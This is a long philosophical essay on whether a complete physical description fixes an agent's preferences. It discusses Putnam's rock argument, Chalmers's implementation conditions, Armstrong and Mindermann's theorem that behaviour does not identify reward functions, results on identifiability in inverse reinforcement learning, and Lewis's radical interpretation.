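
Dai and his critics all assumed that someone with a full physical description could tell which program an object was running. Porter attacked this assumption in *Consciousness*. A computer or a brain can be in any of a vast number of exact physical states. When we say that it is in a certain computational state, we group many of these together and ignore their differences. For example, a circuit in the first drinks machine may count as holding a "1" at either 4.9 or 5.1 volts. Porter objected that the states can be grouped in many ways, and he challenged functionalists to name the one true grouping. He argued that if the choice is up to an observer, a person's thoughts cannot be computational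 states of her brain.

The first commenter to reply saw no need for a single true grouping of physical states. When somebody starts Excel, we can describe the event as a program starting, a series of machine instructions, logic gates switching or current flowing. These descriptions are all correct and differ only in how much detail they give. This is a good answer when the coarser description follows from the finer one, as it does here, but it isn't enough if someone can group the same physical states differently and get an unrelated program.

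The philosopher John Searle claimed that this is possible for almost any object. Shagrir recounts in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that Searle argued the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word-processing program. Searle stresses in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that programs are defined in purely formal terms. The same program can run on silicon chips or brass gears because only the pattern matters, and Searle thought that a pattern found in so many materials could be found nearly everywhere.

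Preston distinguishes this argument from one that Searle considered more fundamental. Searle held that even if a stricter definition of computation ruled out the wall, computation would still consist in handling symbols, and something is a symbol only to somebody who treats it as one. He summed this up in a letter to The New York Review of Books as "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He thought that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, but he did not rule out that someone might.

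Hilary Putnam went further and offered a proof, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), about finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Light, gravity and other signals from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats. Let s1 be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the range in the second, and so on up to s7. We can then define a new state, a, as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and another, b, as being in s2, s4 or s6. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's A, B, A, B, A, B, A. With suitable groupings, the same method can match the rock to any automaton that takes no input.

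If this is all that implementation requires, Dai's search is useless. On Putnam's argument, a rock would match every program of this kind, including those that contain utility functions, so it would have every preference that such programs can express. Nesov feared the opposite problem, that most objects would match nothing.

### Chalmers on what implementation requires

The reply that concerns Dai most is Chalmers's (1996) *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, which argues that Putnam matched the rock to only one run of the automaton. To implement an automaton, an object must go on to state b *whenever* it is in state a, however it got there. Putnam's rock fails this condition, because a slightly different draught or ray of light at 12:03 might have sent it into some other state. The object must also reproduce every transition in the automaton's rule, including those that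 do not occur in this run. If the rule also takes C to D, there must be physical states for C and D, and the first must reliably lead to the second. Chalmers compares a person with a wind-up toy, or a videotape of her life. The toy could go through the same sequence of states as she does, but it would do so whatever happened around it.

A tape recording of "tea, tea, coffee" could reproduce what the first drinks machine served one morning. But nobody would say that the tape preferred tea, because if a delivery of tea had arrived before the third customer, the machine would have served tea and the tape would still have given coffee.

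Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes Chalmers's use of what would have happened. He sets out to prove only that, over a limited period, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the states the automaton actually passes through. Whether a trace is enough for experience is a hard question. Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's puzzle about blocking a connection in a part of the system that happens to be idle. The block changes what the system would do in other circumstances but nothing that is going on in it, so it seems odd that the block could alter what the system is experiencing now. The puzzle has much less force against preferences, since facts about what someone would choose are part of the preference itself.

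Chalmers also found that his conditions were easier to meet than he wanted. Suppose an object contains a clock, which is a part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which is a part that stays at whatever setting it is in. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's other settings provide extra physical states to represent the parts of the automaton that a given run never visits. Any such object implements every automaton that takes no input. Most physical systems contain a dial, since even a mark on a rock will do. Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

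Automata with inputs are harder to find by accident, but Chalmers found a loophole here too. If an object has a dial and records every input it receives, it implements every finite automaton that would give the same outputs for the same inputs. Chalmers illustrates this with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it is given, while the other does a long calculation to test whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and a memory for inputs to the first machine, it implements the second. Similarly, the table machine would implement both the first and the second drinks machine if we gave it an idle dial and a roll of paper on which it printed the stock list at every sale. By this standard, the search could no longer distinguish machines that differ only inside.

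Chalmers's solution is to describe a system's state as a list of substates that can vary independently, with a rule that specifies what happens for every combination. He calls this a combinatorial-state automaton. To implement one, an object needs a separate physical region for each substate, and the regions must affect one another in the right way. The first drinks machine satisfies this requirement. If we change the number in its tea cell from 3 to 0, it will serve tea only when there is nothing else. The table machine has no equivalent part, so we would have to rewrite three separate lines of its table to get the same result, and the paper roll makes no difference. By this standard, very few objects implement any given complex program, and which ones do depends on their causes and effects rather than on an observer's decision to see a pattern in them.

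### The gate that computes two functions

Under Chalmers's standard, a rock doesn't implement a word processor, but one object can still implement more than one program. A simple example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, and low otherwise. Engineers may let high voltage stand for 1 and low for 0, or the other way round.

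| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is AND. In the last column, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, which is OR. On either convention, the gate is perfectly reliable and responds correctly to every possible input, so Chalmers's conditions give no reason to choose one function over the other.

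Shagrir gets a similar result without reversing the labels. His gate outputs between 5 and 10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 in all other cases. It computes AND if we count everything above 5 volts as 1, and OR if we count everything above 2.5 volts as 1. Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND on both conventions. By alternating the two kinds, he gets a chain of four gates that performs AND four times on one convention, and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He thinks a very large machine built in the same way could run two equally complex programs at once. He accepts that a fuller description of the gate, with three voltage levels instead of two, entails both two-level descriptions, so there is no dispute about what the gate does. He is arguing against the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind,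 because on that view such a machine might have two minds.

For preferences, this ambiguity is less damaging than it looks. Suppose the first drinks machine stores its numbers in three binary digits: 011 for tea, 010 for coffee and 001 for water. If we reverse the convention, the same voltages read 100, 101 and 110, which are 4, 5 and 6. The comparison circuit, which picked the largest number under the old convention, picks the smallest under the new one. We would now describe the machine as storing penalties and serving the drink with the smallest penalty, which is still tea. Each penalty is 7 minus the old number, so putting a minus sign in front of the penalties turns them back into utilities of −4, −5 and −6. These are the original 3, 2 and 1 with 7 subtracted from each, which is the same utility function with a different zero point. Two quite different accounts of the program can therefore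 give exactly the same preferences.

The two readings conflict only if we also allow that the machine may be flawed. Someone might adopt the new convention, claim that 4, 5 and 6 are utilities, and conclude that the machine really favours water but has a faulty comparison circuit. We cannot refute this from the voltages. But the disagreement is about what counts as a fault, which was already the weak point in Dai's reply before anyone asked what "implements" means.

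Physical outputs also limit the ambiguity. Shagrir considers using a system's inputs and outputs to decide which program it is running, and finds a problem with every version. If we describe the outputs abstractly, we can regroup them as we regrouped the voltages, so a slight movement of an arm can count as moving or as keeping still. If we describe them physically, a robot with metal arms can never run the same program as a person with arms of flesh. That is a serious problem for someone who thinks that minds are programs and that it doesn't matter what they run on. Someone looking for preferences can accept physical outputs more easily, because preferences are about outcomes in the world, and changing the voltage convention does not change tea into water.

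One object might still contain two rankings. Chalmers grants that a single piece of matter may be associated with more than one mind, for example if a powerful future computer ran two AI programs at once. Dai's own agent, with its master and its slave, is such a case. The search ought to return two utility functions for such an object, each correct for a different part, so the physical description would not be missing anything.

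### How much of Dai's reply survives

Porter's claim that ascribing preferences to a physical system is *always* a matter of interpretation is too strong for some machines. Suppose someone found a drinks machine in the desert, with no manual and no maker to ask, and it had a cell for each drink, a unit for weighing up gambles and a circuit that served whatever scored highest. By changing the contents of one cell at a time and observing the machine's choices, she could work out its utility function up to scale and zero point. She would be relying on the meaning of "utility function", just as people who find tables in a physical description rely on the meaning of "table", so if this is interpretation, it is a harmless kind.

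She would, however, be assuming that the machine was in working order. That assumption is reasonable for a machine whose parts fit together so neatly, but Dai's search does not establish it, and it is false of human beings. People misremember, give in to temptation and act on beliefs they would drop after a minute's thought. Dai allowed for flawed implementations because otherwise no human being would match anything, but his method then could not distinguish a person who wants the result she gets from one who wants something else and fails to get it. His reply therefore works for machines that carry out a utility function without error, but for people it depends on a theory of flaws that no one in the thread provided.

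## Do all the physical facts settle on one utility function?

Dai needed a theory of flaws because one object could be a flawed implementation of several utility functions. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann considered an observer who knows everything an agent would ever do but has no such theory. They proved that this observer cannot rule out any utility function, and argued that looking for the simplest explanation would not help.

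### A planner and a reward function

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a person is always in one of a list of situations. She takes an action, which leads to another situation with a certain probability. Her policy, π, is the rule that gives her action in every situation, including those she will never meet. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A perfectly rational person would act to get the highest expected total reward, so the reward function serves as a utility function. People are not perfectly rational, so the setting also includes a planner, p, which is the procedure, good or flawed, that turns what she values into behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so p(R) = π. A planner and a reward function fit her policy if together they produce it.

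The observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the world works, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. His only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. A mother's devoted behaviour therefore fits both a reward function for helping her children and one for harming them.

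This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow Everitt and colleagues' result that, whatever the observer does, his actions are, under some reward function, at least half as bad for her as the worst actions possible under any reward function. One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission thought this part added little to Everitt's work, and that the new and important part was the one about simplicity.

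The paper also compares the first theorem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is loose, because a fact about what a person wants, if there is one, is a fact about what is. The comparison fits better if nobody can report her wants without making a normative assumption about which of her actions are mistakes.

### Cake on eight days out of ten

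Suppose a woman chooses between cake and salad at lunch, and takes cake on 8 days out of 10. Many researchers would describe her as a noisy chooser, who picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. The odds of cake are 4 to 1, so the two utilities must differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a shortcut, since the logarithms of the choice probabilities are themselves a reward function that fits. Here they are −0.22 for cake and −1.61 for salad, which also differ by 1.39.

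But perhaps salad is worth 1 more to her than cake, and the smell of baking adds 2.39 to the pull of the cake when she reaches the counter. The net pull towards cake is still 1.39, so she still takes it on 8 days out of 10. Or perhaps salad is worth 1.39 more to her and her planner runs backwards, picking each option with a probability proportional to e raised to *minus* its utility. Finally, she may not care what she eats, and take cake four times as often as salad out of habit.

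| Account of her behaviour | Utility of cake minus utility of salad | What a kind friend should bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | 1.39 | Cake |
| A liking for salad, and a bias towards cake | −1 | Salad |
| A reversed planner and a reversed reward function | −1.39 | Salad |
| Habit without preference | 0 | Either |

Moving her to a room where she can't smell the cake wouldn't settle which of these accounts is right. If she chose salad there, most people would conclude that the smell had been misleading her. But her policy already includes what she would do in that room, and we can adjust the other accounts to match. For example, she may like cake only when she can smell it.

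Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates this with a chocolate auction. The auctioneer mentions a random number before each sale, and the bidder's offer moves towards it. Armstrong lists six combinations of preference and bias that lead to the same bids. In one, the bidder prefers milk chocolate and the number biases her. In another, she enjoys naming prices close to numbers she has just heard, so moving her offer towards the number is not a mistake. In others, she prefers dark chocolate but bids more for the milk because the auctioneer calls it "sweet" and the dark "sour".

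We could let her choose the number herself. If she enjoys naming prices close to the number, she should choose a low one, so that she can enjoy herself and pay less. If the number biases her instead, she may choose the price she would have bid anyway. But someone could still explain this second choice without bias, by supposing that she also likes to state her true valuation when asked. Armstrong admits that this explanation looks contrived, but thinks it looks that way only because we already assume a lot about people, such as that they want money and are fairly good at getting it.

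Asking the woman what she wants does not settle the question, because what she says is part of her behaviour, and every account of her planner must cover it too. Davidson raised the same difficulty about the two cups. If her planner runs backwards, she will say that she loves cake because saying so does not serve her. Armstrong made a similar point to a commenter who hoped that remarks such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" would settle the matter. Such remarks cannot settle it on their own, because somebody has to decide whether to believe them.

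### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

A reversed planner sounds absurd, and the natural reaction is to reject it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. They then give three pairs that fit any policy π:

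- The planner always outputs π, and the reward is 0 for everything. The person wants nothing.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The person is a perfect maximiser of doing what she does.
- The planner always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. This is the mirror image of the second pair.

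They call these pairs degenerate. All three are simple. Suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits is 10,000 bits long. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If those lines take at most c bits, each degenerate pair needs a program of at most 10,000 + c bits, so no pair that fits can be simpler than a degenerate one by more than c bits.

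The second proof concerns the reversed pair, (−p, −R). For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). When −p receives the reversed reward function, the two minus signs cancel, and −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. Adding or removing two minus signs takes very little code, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) have almost the same complexity. If the sensible account of someone is that she hates pain and is good at avoiding it, there is another account of about the same length in which she loves pain and is very bad at getting it.

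Both proofs depend on a choice of programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name and every other pair takes a million characters to write. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

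Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that penalising slowness would not exclude the second degenerate pair. Its planner would ordinarily have to run π once for every available action to find the one with reward 1, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can recognise this special case and run π just once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would allow mixtures of them, such as one that uses the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the rest.

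This shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, which would not matter much if the sensible pair were just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is a good deal more complex. Their first reason is that it has to contain exact information about human error. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person would have to give the size of this effect for her and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

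They also argue that this information is not all in the policy, because judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Their last reason is that people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without success. The referee who played down the first theorem also wanted firmer support for an earlier version of this assumption, but found their reply convincing.

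### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing on LessWrong, was not convinced. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, so any program for one of them has to produce the policy. Suppose the shortest way to produce a human policy is to run the sensible planner on the sensible reward function. Then the shortest program for a degenerate pair would contain the sensible pair plus a few extra lines, and a search that started with the shortest programs would find the sensible pair first. Kokotajlo didn't believe this was the case, but he thought Armstrong and Mindermann had given no good reason to rule it out. They had argued that the sensible pair is complex, but a human policy is complex too, because it comes from a huge number of interconnected neurons. They needed to show that the pair is more complex than the shortest program that produces the policy.

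He also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with initial conditions and laws. There are degenerate pairs here too, such as an empty beginning with a "law" that lists everything that happens afterwards. Physicists have not finished their search for the laws either, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to them.

Armstrong agreed that the first half of the argument had much stronger formal support than the conjecture. He answered that the sensible pair contains more information than the policy, because it also implies how far the person falls short of her own goals in every situation. For instance, it implies that paying more because of a random number is a mistake and that paying more for better chocolate is not. In the degenerate pairs, she either never falls short or falls short by the same amount at every step. He compared the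 pairs to two compressed files that unpack to the same picture, one of which also unpacks to a second, complicated picture. The file with the second picture must be larger, unless that picture is easy to compute from the first. Kokotajlo said that this begged the question, since on his hypothesis there is an easy way to compute it. Armstrong granted that there might be, but took the failure to find an easy way as evidence against the hypothesis.

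Kokotajlo was right that the conjecture is unproved, since nobody knows the shortest program for a person's behaviour. But his hypothesis isn't very likely, because it requires the way people work to divide neatly into a goal and a method of pursuing it. One commenter said he would be astonished if some reward in people's heads drove everything they did.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the reversed pair is still a problem. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit it takes. If the reversed pair took three more bits than the sensible one, it would be one eighth as likely, and no observation could change those odds, because the two pairs predict the same behaviour. Even a three-bit difference is hard to justify, since "take the largest" and "take the smallest" are equally easy to program.

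Kokotajlo objected that one can put a double negative into any theory, and that this does not make simplicity useless elsewhere. But the double negative does no harm there. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle where Einstein's equations predict it will go. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite. But someone who uses the reversed reward function to try to give a woman what she wants will do the opposite.

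### What we can learn if we know the planner

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Researchers in this field usually start by assuming a planner, and can then prove exactly how much uncertainty is left. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts reward functions into groups whose members would all produce the same data. We don't need to know which member of a group is the true one if they all imply the same answer to our question, such as which policy is best.

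One harmless change to the rewards is called potential shaping. It assigns every place s a credit, Φ(s). Whenever the agent moves, it adds the credit of the place she enters, multiplied by a discount γ for the delay, and subtracts the credit of the place she leaves. A move from s to s′ that used to bring R now brings R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose a café has a credit of 10, everywhere else has 0, and a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much (γ = 0.9). Entering the café then adds 9. Leaving at the next step subtracts 10, which counts as 9 because of the delay. The two cancel, so the change gives her no reason to visit or avoid the café.

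Another change to the reward function leaves an agent's choices the same only while the environment stays the same. Suppose that a certain action leads to the toss of a fair coin. A reward of 5 for either result has the same average as a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so we can't tell from the agent's choices which is right. If someone later bends the coin so that it usually lands heads, different actions may be best under the two reward functions. We can often remove this kind of uncertainty by watching an agent in several environments.

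According to Skalse and colleagues, a noisy chooser's behaviour determines her reward function except for these two kinds of change. A perfect maximiser's behaviour reveals less. If the woman at lunch always took cake, we would know that she preferred it, but not by how much. Because she wavers, we can calculate that the gap in utility is 1.39. This figure depends on how noisy we assume her to be. If utility influenced her choices twice as strongly, the gap would be 0.69, though this uncertainty affects only the scale.

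Later theorems describe more exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a formula for all the reward functions that fit a certain kind of noisy chooser. We can pick any numbers for the value to her of being in each situation at each time, as long as the values at the end are 0. Each set of values gives exactly one reward function that fits her behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind from finite lists of situations and actions to continuous ranges. A change in the rewards leaves the best behaviour the same if and only if, for someone already behaving that way, none of her actions would be better or worse than her average if the change were her only reward.

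So if we knew the planner, most of the remaining uncertainty would make no difference to any decision, but we don't know it for human beings. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and the thesis *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* expresses doubt that any simple model could fully capture how human preferences lead to behaviour. An observer who assumed that the woman was a noisy chooser would infer a gap of 1.39 in favour of cake, with the same confidence even if she really preferred salad.

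### Beliefs and wants can trade off

The theorems on inverse reinforcement learning usually also assume that the agent knows the probability of everything that might happen. Without that assumption, even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour can fit two utility functions that lead to different decisions. For example, a man's decision about whether to take an umbrella might fit two readings. In the first, he thinks rain has a probability of 0.5. In the second, he thinks it has a probability of 0.8, but all his utilities for rainy days are 0.625 times as large as in the first, and those for dry days are 2.5 times as large.

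| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading: umbrella | 8 | 2 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 |
| First reading: no umbrella | 1 | 10 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 |
| Second reading: umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 |
| Second reading: no umbrella | 0.625 | 25 | 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 25 = 5.5 |

The expected utilities match because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. The same method works for any act and any probabilities above zero. If we multiply the probability of a state by some number, we divide every utility in that state by the same number. The man would leave the umbrella at home whether he thought rain was as likely as not, or thought it probable and cared less about what happens to him on wet days.

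Watching him learn does not help either. Suppose he sees a dark cloud, which is three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. On the first reading, the probability of rain rises to 0.75, so taking the umbrella is worth 6.5 and going without is worth 3.25. On the second, it rises to about 0.92, and the values are 5 and 2.5. He takes the umbrella on both readings, and on both it is worth exactly twice as much as going without.

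The difference matters to anyone who knows more than he does. Suppose there is no cloud, but his wife has seen a reliable forecast that puts the probability of rain at 0.8. If the first reading is right, he has underestimated the chance of rain. With the correct probability, taking the umbrella is worth 6.8 and leaving it is worth 2.8, so she should hand it to him. If the second reading is right, he already had the correct probability, and she should leave the umbrella where it is. The commenter had this kind of trade-off in mind when warning that replacing an agent's initial probabilities could erase part of what it wants.

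The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids the problem because its gambles come with stated probabilities. Decision theorists who also have to infer the probabilities usually assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. That assumption gives a single answer, but choices alone do not show that it is true. People sometimes value the same thing differently in different circumstances, and a man may care less about money when he is ill.

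### Does it help to see inside the mind?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what an agent does, whereas Porter and Dai were arguing about a complete physical description, which also covers what happens inside her. Armstrong later distinguished three kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, we can find out what she would do in response to any input. With white-box access, we also know her algorithm, meaning her internal parts and how they affect one another. With structured white-box access, we also have labels that identify some parts as beliefs, others as preferences and others as the mechanism that selects actions. Complete access of one kind does not give us the next, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour and the same algorithm can be labelled in many ways.

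A complete physical description gives white-box access, provided that it settles which algorithm the woman at lunch is running. This tells us more than watching her does. Suppose we found a state in her brain that rose and fell with the appeal of each dish, and could make her switch to salad by lowering it for cake, much like changing the number in the drinks machine's tea cell. We could then reject the idea that she chooses by a fixed habit that doesn't depend on value.

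Armstrong thinks the labels are still too loosely constrained. We could call nearly everything in her head the mechanism that selects actions, and treat the "beliefs" and "preferences" as channels that only pass information to it. This is another form of the planner that ignores rewards, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because we don't have to say where one part ends and the next begins. Functionalists have a good answer, which is that a mere channel does not play the role of a preference, even if we label it one.

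Their answer is less successful when the agent may be making mistakes, as an example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. Two utility functions that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her choice. She may want the money, and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will.

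Armstrong and Mindermann give a short program for each version of Alice. The first computes a number from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The second computes a number from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Someone with white-box access could tell the two programs apart without any labels, because one number depends physically on the cards and the other on Bob.

But suppose we find the second program, whose number is low when Bob looks confident. The paper takes this number to be Alice's estimate of her own chance of winning. On this reading, she judges Bob correctly and calls because she expects to lose and wants to. The same wiring also fits if the number is her estimate of *Bob's* chance of winning. In that case, she mistakes his confidence for bluffing and calls because she expects to win and wants his money.

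More facts about Alice would help, but we would still need assumptions to interpret them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. If she then threw away a winning hand, most of us would conclude that she wanted him to win. We would be assuming that people who know the cards act sensibly on what they know, which is a very plausible normative assumption. We would need a similar assumption to interpret a brain scan that showed Alice's brain using the same number in her other games, because we would have to decide in which games she was judging well.

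The label "preferences" may also not correspond to any part of the brain. One commenter suggested that preferences might be something observers compute from many features of an agent, none of which is itself a preference. Armstrong agreed that ascribing preferences is a way of interpreting an agent, much as in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Another commenter thought that the simplest description of an agent would often still separate its preferences from the rest. When hockey teams change ends after the first period, for example, saying that each side now wants to score in the other goal is much shorter than describing every player's movements again. Armstrong agreed that this was worth investigating. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, a few assumptions about what preferences are like would be enough to divide a brain into plausible parts. In the pessimistic one, beliefs,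 preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them.

Porter cannot cite the theorem as proof that the physical facts don't settle our preferences, because it assumes an observer who sees only behaviour. An opponent could accept the theorem and still hold that the way the brain works favours one account of our preferences. But the opponent would have to explain why the reversed account of a person is wrong about her, when it describes every neuron the same way as the sensible account and differs only in which of her actions it counts as successes.

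## Which further rules could single out one utility function?

A mother's care for her children could also be explained by her wanting to harm them and being very bad at it. To reject that explanation, we need a rule in addition to the facts about what her body and brain do. The philosopher David Lewis proposed one decades before Porter and Dai's exchange. Several researchers have since tried to write such rules precisely enough that a computer with unlimited time could follow them.

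### Lewis's constraints on interpreting Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. The physical facts include the masses and charges of his particles, his whole history, and which physical events in him depend on which others. Lewis asks how these facts determine the rest, and sets aside how anyone would find it out in practice. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not want different things, although there might be two equally correct ways to interpret them both.

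His answer relies on what everybody knows about people. We know roughly how beliefs and desires are related to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. A system of beliefs and desires counts as Karl's if it more or less conforms to these platitudes. Lewis allows no scientific discoveries among them, because adding one would change the subject. He lists six principles and admits that he may have missed some:

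- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Of all the things he could do, the one he does should have the highest expected utility.
- *Charity*: He should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, in our opinion.
- *Truthfulness*: His attitudes to speech should fit a convention of telling the truth. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he should want not to say it when there is no lion.
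- *Generativity*: A finite and fairly simple set of rules should give the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: What he can be brought to say should normally express what he believes.
- *Triangle*: His beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis leans towards a method that uses only Rationalization and Charity to find out what Karl wants. It treats Karl's speech as more behaviour to explain, and works out what his words mean afterwards. Lewis would therefore not need to decide in advance whether to believe the woman at lunch who says that she loves cake.

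Rationalization counts against the reversed account of the mother. If she wants to harm her children and knows what food does, feeding them is one of the worst things she could do. Someone could rescue the account by supposing she thinks food is poisonous. But she has watched her children eat and thrive, so Charity rules out this belief. Neither principle would be enough alone, because a strange enough belief can make sense of any desire.

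Lewis's improved version of charity allows Karl to disagree with us about some things. There must be one way of learning from evidence that would lead to roughly our beliefs if given our evidence, and to roughly Karl's if given his. There must also be one set of basic values that would lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's given his. The word "roughly" allows for differences in upbringing, since Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

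This is a normative assumption. Lewis anticipates the objection that our view of what Karl ought to want is only an opinion, and answers, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply to someone who wants us to use other standards, but it doesn't explain why our values should help determine Karl's at all. On a crude version of Charity, an interpreter who enjoyed cruelty would have some reason to attribute cruelty to the mother.

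Charity can also favour conflicting explanations of the same action. When Alice calls at poker, she may have read Bob correctly and want to lose, or she may have misread him and want his money. Both explanations give her a good reason to call. The first is more charitable about her beliefs, while the second is more charitable about her desires if we assume that most people at a poker table want to win.

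Lewis expected some trouble of this kind. He thought it hard to deny that in some cases no interpretation satisfies every principle and different compromises give different answers, and he suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refused to accept that two conflicting accounts of someone's beliefs and desires could both satisfy the principles *perfectly*. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, and no formal result could refute it.

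### The defective calculator

Dai needed a theory of flaws, and Lewis supplied part of one in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of its causes and effects. Suppose that one calculator is made with a defect, so that the state has different effects in it. Looking at this calculator alone would give us no reason to connect the state with that number. Lewis thinks we should still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in the 58C generally.

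He treats people the same way. The right interpretation of Karl comes from whichever scheme works best for Karl's kind as a whole, including what its members would do in other circumstances. Karl might therefore have a state that counts as a desire for fame even though it does not do in him what such a desire normally does.

We can apply this to the drinks machine that has its largest number in the tea cell but serves the drink with the smallest. If a thousand other machines of the same model serve the drink with the largest number, this one is a faulty tea machine. If they all serve the drink with the smallest, a smaller number means a more preferred drink, and this machine is working properly. On Lewis's view, physical facts about the other machines are enough, so we don't need the designer's plan.

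Someone still has to decide which kind a thing belongs to. Karl is a human being, but he also belongs to many narrower groups. Lewis admits that the best schemes for different groups may conflict, or that several schemes may tie for a single group. To the extent that they conflict, he says, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate. We could then ascribe to Karl only the attitudes that all the best schemes assign him or, "more daringly", every attitude that any of them assigns him. The first option could leave gaps in Karl's ranking, which would violate the completeness condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under the second, he might both prefer tea to coffee and prefer coffee to tea.

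Comparing one member of a kind with others also cannot reveal a flaw that the whole kind shares. If everyone bids more for chocolate after hearing a high number, looking at other bidders will not tell us whether this is a mistake or an odd taste. Lewis says failures to play the normal role must be exceptional, but many biases that make human preferences hard to infer are common.

### Tea until 2200

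Even without flaws, the principles may allow perverse interpretations. Suppose a woman leaves money to a café so that it will always serve its customers tea. On a perverse interpretation, she wants them to have tea until the year 2200 and mud from then on, and expects her money to bring this about. She then has a good reason for the gift, and her evidence doesn't contradict her expectation, because all of it comes from before 2200. If we object that she has never mentioned mud, the perverse interpreter can reinterpret her words in the same way, taking "tea" to mean tea until 2200 and mud afterwards.

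Lewis later appealed to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things, to exclude such interpretations. Being tea, for example, is more natural than being tea before 2200 or mud after it. On his view, if two interpretations otherwise do equally well, the correct one ascribes attitudes about more natural properties.

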